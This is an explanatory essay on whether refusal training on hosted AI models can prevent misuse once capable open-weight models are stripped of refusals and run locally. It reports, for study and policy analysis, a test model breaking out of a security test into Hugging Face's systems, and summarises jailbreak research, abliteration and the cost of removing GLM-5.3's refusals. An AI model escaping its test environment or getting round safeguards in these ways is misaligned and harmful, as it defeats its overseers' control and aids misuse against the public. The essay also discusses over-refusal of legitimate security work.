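# Can refusal training on frontier AI models prevent misuse once capable open-weight models run locally?

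## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that sell access to the most capable AI models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a bank's network. Other developers publish models that anyone can download, and anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals. The downloadable models are weaker than the best guarded models, but for several years they have matched those models within months. Some security researchers and writers on AI policy conclude that refusals on the guarded models cannot prevent misuse. Critics of this argument make two main replies, both of which grant most of these facts but dispute the conclusion.

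### Hosted models, open-weight models and refusals

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. WXXI News, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), compares the weights to the knobs and dials on a machine. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power to run them can use all of the model's capabilities.

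A hosted model, which many writers call "closed" or "closed-weight", is one that users reach only through its provider's servers, where the weights stay. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers with an interest in biological weapons, explains that this helps with safety because the company can see what people ask and add safeguards, and users cannot retrain the model to remove them. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. One common safeguard placed around the model is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them. The provider can also close a user's account or take the whole model offline.

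An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are now Chinese, and lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device and others need specialised hardware. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is loose because their developers don't usually publish the training data or code, as Hall (2026) points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

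Local use means running a model on hardware that the user controls, so that no provider can see or stop what happens. Open weights make local use possible, but many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to models that other companies run, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count that Hall cites. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can keep logs and cut people off, much as the provider of a hosted model can. The argument is about people who run models locally instead.

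Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests its developer judges harmful. According to WXXI News, large numbers of workers teach models when and how to refuse, but the models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some innocent ones, and users have got past refusals by phrasing the request as a poem. The training also does not remove the model's knowledge. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes refusal as a thin layer of behaviour over whatever the model learned from its training text, so a model that declines to discuss a dangerous virus may still hold the facts about it in its weights.

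Users can get past a refusal in two ways. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make the model answer while the safeguard is still in place. On a hosted model, the user has to try it where the provider can monitor the attempt. Stripping permanently removes refusals from a copy of the model by changing its weights, and usually requires a copy of those weights. The result is a stripped model, which sites that share such models call "abliterated" or "uncensored".

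### The argument in six steps

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. With that term added, the argument runs:

1. Some harmful uses need a model with at least a certain level of capability.
2. The hosted frontier models that reach this level carry safeguards.
3. After a lag, open-weight models reach the same level.
4. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.
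5. A person who intends harm can run the stripped model.
6. So the safeguards on hosted models do not stop that person.

How much this matters depends on the harm. A model contributes to a harm only so far as it gives uplift, meaning what it adds to what the person could do with other available means. For some harms, such as a crude scam e-mail, a small, old model already gives all the uplift anyone needs, so a scammer can use a stripped model today and doesn't need a frontier one. For harms where only a frontier model gives enough uplift, the lag matters, meaning the time between a hosted model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. *The Open-Weight Problem* puts the lag at roughly three months, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put it at somewhat under a year.

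The capability a task requires stays the same as models improve. If a task needs a model as good as the best one in January, an open-weight model that reaches that level in August is enough, however far hosted models have advanced by then. This is less simple when an attacker faces a defender, because the defender may be using a more capable model by August.

The removal step would fail if developers could make their models tamper-resistant enough. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard in the weights survives attempts to remove it. Bengio and colleagues judge safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from hosted ones, and add that nobody can recall the weights once they are public. The step about running the model fails for anyone who has neither suitable hardware nor an accomplice who has it.

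The six steps also depend on the unstated assumption that people whom a hosted model turns away will move to a tool that does not block them. This is usually called displacement. Hall reports that in the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. This case shows that displacement happens, but the blocked user was the victim of an attack, and an AI company with an urgent reason to switch. The six steps do not establish whether a lone fraudster would do the same.

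### Who makes the case

*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, by the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), is the most pointed recent version of the argument, and it focuses more on surveillance than on refusals. Saxe says that until June 2026, attackers who wanted to use a frontier model had to keep fake accounts alive and coax the model into helping. The greater risk to them was that the provider logged everything, so a later investigation could expose their methods and targets. That changed with GLM-5.2, which he calls the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks on its own. He thinks that training it to comply with any request "should be trivial", and that a group could run it on eight data-centre chips in a warehouse. He expects a black market in access to such models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. He recommends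 getting the best hosted models, including Anthropic's restricted Mythos, to defenders quickly, even if some attackers also gain access.

Much of Saxe's argument rests on impressions. He relies on user reports for the claim that GLM-5.2 comes close to the best hosted models, and he says that logging seems to have held attackers back but gives no figures. A reader's comment under the post also raises a problem for the argument. DeepSeek's V4 models were already very powerful, the commenter writes, yet malicious actors had not taken them up the way they took up Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted programming agent. The commenter guesses that big models are still hard to deploy.

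A forum essay of February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, makes a broader argument. It criticises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for publishing nearly 20,000 words on the risks of AI without mentioning open models. His proposed defences include training the model to refuse, using classifiers to watch its output, and denying dangerous people access. All of these assume that a company keeps the weights on its servers. A user who has the weights can retrain the model to remove the refusals and run it without a classifier, and no company can deny them access.

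The essay also responds to the objection its author hears most often, that hosted models will be so far ahead by the time it matters that their owners can neutralise anything done with an open one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, made this objection in a public exchange. The essay replies that this would require something like worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no country could set up alone or in time. The two sides disagree about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, and neither has much evidence beyond forecasts. The essay's author does not want to ban open models and calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods.

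Academics quoted in the press tend to supply one step of the argument at a time. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago, who says that removing safety features may once have taken an informed and persistent person but is now much easier for the average person. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that he doubts restrictions on American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Stoica is talking about who may build and release models, so someone could agree with him and still think refusals on hosted models are worth having.

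Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains that discussions of AI safeguards ignore the open models already running outside them. *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters story, describes the research behind the complaint. Over 293 days, SentinelOne and a second firm, Censys, examined internet-accessible computers running open models and found hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. They could read the operator's standing instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. The survey covers only machines visible from the public internet, so it would miss criminals who run models on machines that aren't.

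Anthropic accepts much of the argument. In its statement on open weights, it says that applying guardrails to such models or monitoring their use is very difficult, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. Anthropic's hosted models compete with open-weight ones, so its statement alone would be weak evidence, but Bengio and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

### Preventing, reducing and postponing misuse

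One reply is that safeguards create friction, meaning they add cost and effort for misusers. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. They also note that a hosting site creates a significant barrier for casual misusers when it takes a model down, though motivated ones can still find a copy.

The other reply is that delay helps defenders. During the lag, the capability exists only behind a provider's safeguards, which gives defenders preparation time, meaning time to act before anyone has the capability without those safeguards. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the lag at about six months and counts it as time to warn people and prepare. But its author is writing there about AI systems turning against humans. For human misuse, he expects governments to act after a first small disaster.

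Both replies can be right even if the six-step argument is sound. Safeguards prevent misuse if people who want harmful help from a model don't get it, reduce misuse if fewer people get it, and postpone misuse if people get it later. Writers on both sides switch between these claims, often within a paragraph.

Suppose a town's only hardware shop stops selling spray paint to teenagers after a run of graffiti. The walls stay clean for six months, which gives the council time to put a washable coating on them. Then a market stall opens ten miles away and sells to anyone. Of the twenty teenagers who wanted paint, three take the bus to the stall, and that weekend there is fresh graffiti on the station wall. The stall shows that the shop's rule failed to prevent graffiti, but the rule still delayed it by six months, and seventeen of the teenagers stayed at home.

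The stall does not refute either of those benefits, though other facts might. If one of the three starts reselling cans at school, most of the seventeen will have paint within days (Saxe's black market would spread stripped models in the same way). If the three who took the bus had done nearly all the painting, the drop from twenty to three overstates the rule's effect. And if the council spent the six months on other business, the town gained only six months of clean walls.

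Saxe writes in his post that there is now no stopping attackers, so he denies that misuse can be prevented. Yet he also writes that attackers had faced "serious friction" two weeks earlier, and he dates the arrival of capable hosted agents to the previous November, about seven months before GLM-5.2. If he is right about both, the safeguards on hosted models had reduced misuse and postponed it by more than half a year. A single attacker using a model whose refusals have been removed is enough to refute the claim of prevention. Testing the claims that safeguards reduce or postpone misuse would require knowing how many blocked users give up, how long the delay is, and what defenders do with the extra time.

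## What the safeguards on a hosted model do

Refusals can reduce or postpone misuse only if they stop some of the people who attempt it. On a hosted model, they work alongside other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, classifiers, later detection using stored records, and action against the people it catches. Anthropic describes much the same set for its model Claude Fable 5 and adds controls on who gets access.

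### One request through a hosted system

Suppose a user asks a hosted model for a program that breaks into a web server through a known flaw. Security testers hired to look for weaknesses need such programs, but so do thieves, who may ask in the same words.

The provider checks the account first. Anthropic does not offer its models in some countries and blocks connections from them. Its usage policy forbids customers from creating malware but allows security testing that the system's owner has authorised. People who do such testing can apply for looser limits. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from it.

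Next, a classifier checks the request. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to sort requests into four categories. It prohibits ransomware and other malware. Work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), counts as "high-risk dual use". Anthropic also blocks these requests until it has better ways of limiting them to people it knows, so the imagined request is blocked for both the tester and the thief. Scanning publicly accessible systems counts as low-risk, and Anthropic intends to allow much of it but still blocks a large fraction. Debugging and log analysis count as benign.

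With looser classifiers, the request would reach the model, which may refuse because of its training, or may answer only in part, for example by explaining how to patch the flaw without supplying the program. Another classifier can then check the answer and block it before the user sees it. For GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity instead of its text.

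The provider usually keeps a record of each exchange, so investigators and automated monitors can later find patterns that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human matches. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Refusal training did not stop the operation, but Anthropic still uncovered it and banned the accounts.

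Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The previous edition gave 1.45 million for the half-year before. Users appealed 398,000 times, and the company reversed its decision in 42,000 cases. It also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse.

The totals are a poor measure of how many dangerous people lost access. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from an unsupported country or breaching its commercial terms, and one operator can hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic traced a single pool of nearly 5,000 accounts to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who it says were using them to copy Claude's abilities.

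### How refusal training works

Developers usually start by collecting harmful requests, pairing each with a suitable refusal, and adjusting the model's weights until it tends to respond the same way. The model then also refuses many requests that were not among the examples. But no collection covers every case, and a few thousand refusals don't show clearly why one question about poisons is acceptable and another is not.

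The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers many requests, a grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader, often another model, works from a written policy on what the model being trained may help with. A model that reasons before it answers can also apply the policy to new cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this reasoning helps models follow OpenAI's policies and resist attempts to bypass them. OpenAI also has other models write jailbreaks and trains Astra to withstand them.

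In refusal training, the grader has to penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers. If it penalised only harmful answers, the model would learn to refuse everything, because a refusal would never score badly. The model can't always tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because often the words are the same and the difference lies in who is asking. So the developer has to decide how many harmful answers to risk to reduce needless refusals.

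When harmful requests are rare, catching a few more of them can mean refusing many more innocent ones. Suppose criminals send 10 of every 10,000 requests about server flaws. A model that refuses nine of those 10 and 2% of the rest turns away about 200 innocent requests. If catching the tenth means refusing 10% of the rest, it turns away about 1,000.

Classifiers involve the same choice. Anthropic's classifiers have a "safety margin", which means they also block requests that are probably harmless but don't look clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warns that they may interrupt defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

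Better training can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI measured this on its own test conversations, which it chose for their difficulty, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use. The developer still has to choose what the model does with requests that remain ambiguous.

### What stays behind when the weights leave

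Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it is the only safeguard on a hosted model that is copied along with them. The account checks, classifiers, logs and bans stay with the provider.

Developers who publish weights also lose the ability to make repairs. When someone reports a jailbreak on a hosted model, the provider can retrain the model or add a classifier, and every user gets the fix. A developer cannot patch an open-weight model in this way, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the time of that report.)

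Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the data before training begins. Like refusal training, this has an effect that stays with the weights, but it withholds knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, which are specialised tools for biologists, but that further training by a user might undo it.

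### How often trained refusals hold

Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot benchmark in July 2026 that mostly measures trained refusals. It tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that the organisation had listed. The testers sent each prompt only once, as text and without a jailbreak, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. They worded the prompts in three ways: the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no particular purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

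The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. Around a third of all responses gave more help with making a weapon or planning an attack than a competent person would have found through an ordinary web search. The testers judged this by running equivalent searches. Fifteen of the 27 models went beyond publicly available information at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

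The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism suspects developers built the safeguards around the questions they expected.

Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request changed from harm to research, although the technical content stayed the same. A terrorist can easily lie about his purpose, so refusals that depend on the stated purpose will stop only those careless enough to admit they intend harm. But a model that ignored the stated purpose would have to either refuse real researchers too or help more of the people who openly say they intend harm.

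The overall figures average results from very different models, from small ones with 7 billion parameters (weights) to large flagships. They also include two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, leaving those two out would raise the outright refusal rate from 57% to about 61%.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a lower bound on the problem, because real users rephrase and ask again. That is fair for users who persist with one of these models. But the pilot provides little evidence about hosted systems, because it included only four hosted models and did not separate any model's refusals from the effects of outer layers such as classifiers. The hosted models also did not uniformly do better than the open-weight ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese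 model MiniMax close behind.

All of these were questions and answers in text, and refusals may hold less well when a model operates a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more vulnerable to misuse in some computer-use settings, including instances where they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. OpenAI says Astra is better than its predecessor at refusing harmful tasks that involve taking actions, such as committing fraud.

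### How much effort it takes to get past the whole system

AISI has experts attack hosted systems to test their safeguards, in cooperation with the companies. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. On this evidence, no provider's layered safeguards could keep out a skilled and patient attacker.

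But the attackers did have to work harder. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older one's safeguards with an already public jailbreak. The newer one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, though, and AISI found safeguards on other subjects much easier to break. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. Across the models AISI compared, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how hard they were to break. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work a company does on its defences.

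Attack methods have improved too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

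The best independent comparison of hosted models is from July 2026. The non-profit research group FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four of them and estimated what an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results:

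| Hosted model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested; $24 for cyber alone |

The dollar amounts measure how hard it was to find a jailbreak with one set of tools, and FAR.AI held back some attacks. FAR.AI also assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many jailbreaks.

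The six-step argument assumes that the hosted models at a given level have safeguards, but some have much weaker ones than others. A user whom Fable 5 refuses does not need an open-weight model if Grok 4.5 is capable enough for the task. Having to spend an expert's working day or $14,000 would probably stop most lone amateurs, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily spend either.

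OpenAI's figures for Astra are for the model alone, without classifiers. On cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI explains in the system card that attacker models wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to score badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise its training material, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker whose jailbreaks it had never used in training.

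A persistent attacker can get past even a 91.5% refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. On a hosted model, each attempt also has to pass the classifiers and leaves a record, and the provider can close the account before the tenth.

### What a provider can learn from its records

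Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report includes five cases in which biologists used Claude for work that could support weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed experiments to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Similar research can help develop vaccines, but the applicants planned to do this work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments.

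In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The safeguards did not stop the project, but they kept the researcher from getting better help from the stronger models.

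In the other three cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, the classifiers did not block the work. Two other projects concerned toxins that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the company did not expect the classifier to stop experts from working on new compounds.

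Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot be the only safeguard in this field. It also wants to keep records, to know which institution a user belongs to, and to limit its models' strongest biological capabilities to users it trusts.

The disclosure does not show that Anthropic stopped a biological attack. The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds the names of institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. It banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for getting round its regional restrictions. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

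The bans did not last either. The operator of the platform in the first case regained access within days, and its users kept reaching Claude through partner services that store no content. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The six-step argument assumes this kind of displacement, though the blocked users here were professional scientists and the operator arranged the switch for them.

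Anthropic could describe that change because the operator had used Claude to write much of the code. It would have had nothing to investigate if the virologists had run a model on their own computers. In another case in the report, a defence researcher in China used Claude to build software for choosing which air defences to attack, and connected it to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic saw the connection and banned the accounts, but it could not monitor or switch off the second model.

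## Why refusals do not survive the release of weights

Refusal training is the only one of a hosted model's safeguards that is part of the weights. A developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but the user can easily disable it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in their survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

### Why a refusal is easy to remove

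A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, from text containing trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Refusal training comes later, uses far less data and leaves that knowledge in place.

The refusals also tend to depend on a small part of the model's internal activity, according to research summarised in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025). Someone with the weights can suppress that part and leave nearly everything else unchanged. Removing knowledge is much harder. Casper and colleagues report that developers struggle to remove or substantially change what a model has learned in pretraining. A person who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model therefore seldom has to teach it anything, because it already learned the relevant material in pretraining.

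Refusals can also weaken by accident. Businesses often train an open-weight model further on their own material, for example to answer customers' questions about a product. This training can weaken the model's refusals even when all the material is harmless.

### What removal did to GLM-5.3

Some of the most detailed recent measurements come from Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). They had found it nearly as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders.

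As released, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes as on a par with Anthropic's own models. The researchers then removed the refusals from a copy and tested it on three standard sets of harmful requests. The copy refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of them, according to the Japanese trade outlet ITmedia, in *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Tom's Hardware gives a single figure of 6%, matching the average of the three, and 14% for a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash.

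An attacker who strips the refusals from GLM-5.3 loses very little of the model's ability. The stripped copy scored the same as the original on science questions, and its results on some of the cyber tests fell by only a few per cent.

Anthropic also tested whether GLM-5.3 would attack a critical system in a simulated world when told to. It refused a direct request. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results of three ways round the refusal, each tried 50 times. The model complied in 64% of trials when the researchers gave it a false cover story, and in 92% when they interfered with its reasoning. The stripped copy complied every time. These trials covered only one kind of situation, so this result doesn't contradict the few refusals that remained on the broader sets of requests.

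Fasano and colleagues add that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards on. But as Vonk explains, the cover story was the only one of the three they could try on Claude. Anthropic's servers don't let users tamper with the model's reasoning in that way, and users don't have the weights. Most of the difference therefore comes from how much access the two companies give users, and it would remain even if Z.ai trained its models to refuse as well as Anthropic does.

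Press accounts usually put the cost at either $4,400 or $1,200, and both figures come from Anthropic. Its researchers used about 2,200 GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour's work by one of the chips that run AI models), which they valued at roughly $4,400. According to Vonk, they estimate in a footnote that a team with previous experience would need about 600 hours, or $1,200.

Tom's Hardware attributes the 2,200 hours to the smaller Flash version, while Vonk and ITmedia attribute them to GLM-5.3 itself. If Tom's Hardware is right, the full model would probably cost more. Tom's Hardware also quotes a rental price of $3.79 an hour for a suitable chip, nearly twice what Anthropic assumed. At that price, 2,200 hours would cost about $8,300 and 600 hours about $2,300. Both are below the $14,000 that FAR.AI estimated as the minimum cost of a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

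Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open-weight models as dangerous. Vonk, who often argues for running models locally, says Anthropic's concern may be both genuine and convenient. Anthropic wrote that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". But Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Vonk notes that Anthropic does not mention this delay. He thinks both accounts can be true, because whatever controls Z.ai added turned out to be removable.

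Some evidence comes from people with no stake in Anthropic's sales. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, had examined GLM-5.3's predecessor two months earlier, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Other developers also removed GLM-5.3's refusals and released modified versions within days of its launch, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic is the only source for the exact refusal rates for now, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can check them.

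Once somebody has paid to remove a model's refusals, everyone else can download the result. Because these stripped versions are released quickly, most people who want one pay nothing for the removal.

### How many stripped models there are

Editing a model's weights directly, known as abliteration, has become the most common way to remove refusals from models on Hugging Face. The site listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in the spring of 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Transformer, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also mention thousands of models stripped of refusals. They say people had made hundreds from OpenAI's gpt-oss alone, an open-weight family released in August 2025.

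Free software now automates much of the work of removing refusals. The Financial Times, working with Alice, a company that tests and secures AI models, used one such tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to a report reprinted in The Irish Times. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with its refusals removed answered a question about releasing a poisonous gas in a crowded room and wrote code to steal credit card details. Google replied that abliteration, a technique for removing refusals, is a known problem for all open models.

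This test shows that the models stop refusing, but not that their answers are correct or contain more than a web search would find. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 were also well behind the best models by then, so an attacker who removed their refusals in ten minutes would have got a less capable model than one who spent thousands of dollars on GLM-5.3.

The tool's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he wants the tool to succeed. The counts are also a poor guide to the number of users, because one person can upload several versions of the same model or download a model many times.

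Not everyone who downloads a model stripped of its refusals means harm. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told WXXI News that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a researcher on terrorism said police might use them to simulate attacks. Gizmodo describes a company that markets a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals, apparently to developers who find mainstream safeguards too sensitive. Its spokesperson says the company's models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, so a company that strips a model can choose to keep some limits.

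Some people use altered models for harm, or try to. On a cybercrime forum, one user asked how to get around a model's guardrails for scam calls, and another recommended the tool from the Financial Times test. In a chat room for supporters of Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. Both are anecdotes, and the second is only a boast. The evidence is stronger for images, where Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

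### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Researchers have responded by looking for safeguards that are harder to remove, and some have focused on limiting the model's dangerous knowledge. If a developer filters dangerous documents out of the pretraining text, the model will still answer dangerous questions once someone removes its refusals, but its answers should be poor.

The most thorough public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered out text related to biological threats. A keyword check flagged documents, and a model then examined the flagged ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

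The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous subject, while the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in as many as 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). The models substantially resisted the retraining throughout. Methods applied after pretraining had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps, and filtering outperformed them by a factor of more than ten.

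Three hundred million tokens is roughly 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books. An attacker would first have to collect that much relevant text, which takes time and some knowledge of the subject. The computing is easier. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so this attack needs around 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹, operations. A single modern data-centre chip can do that in less than a day. The experiment is good evidence that a person without expertise could not quickly restore the missing knowledge, but a state laboratory could carry out a much larger attack.

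The attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user included it with the question or a search tool retrieved it. For example, a model that never learned about a virus can still answer questions about it when given a paper on it. Filtering therefore does little to stop people who already have the right documents. It works best against people who don't know what to look for, provided that the model can't look it up for them.

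Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raises a further doubt in The Irish Times, that a model which has never learned about dangerous material might fail to detect when someone is using it for harm. Filtering would then make refusals worse, because recognising a disguised question about a weapon requires some knowledge of weapons. A developer could compensate with a classifier if it hosted the filtered model, but not if it published the weights.

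Filtering has also failed in practice. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for gpt-oss, but its researchers found the filtering ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. Casper and colleagues suspect that results depend heavily on how a developer filters the data. This is hard to check because developers often don't publish how much text they removed or how much computing power the filtering used. O'Brien and Casper helped write both *Deep Ignorance* and the survey, so the survey's view that filtering can work comes partly from people who developed the technique.

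### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

According to the survey, filtering training data has a lasting effect when developers remove a whole scientific or engineering field, but not when they remove a niche topic within a field or try to change a general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. One likely reason is that a model can infer a missing niche topic from the related material that remains, but can't infer an entire field.

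Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is specialised, such as how particular pathogens behave and how laboratories handle them. A developer can leave most text on these subjects out of the training data and still have a model that writes well, does mathematics and explains school biology. The model will be less useful to virologists, but most customers won't notice.

Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary work. A programmer has to understand how a memory error arises to fix it, and an attacker uses the same knowledge to exploit it. Both can learn this from manuals, bug reports and published fixes. A filter strict enough to remove the skill would remove so much of this material that the model would become worse at programming, which is one of the main things companies pay for. Nobody has shown how to limit offensive hacking without also limiting defensive security,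 and Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

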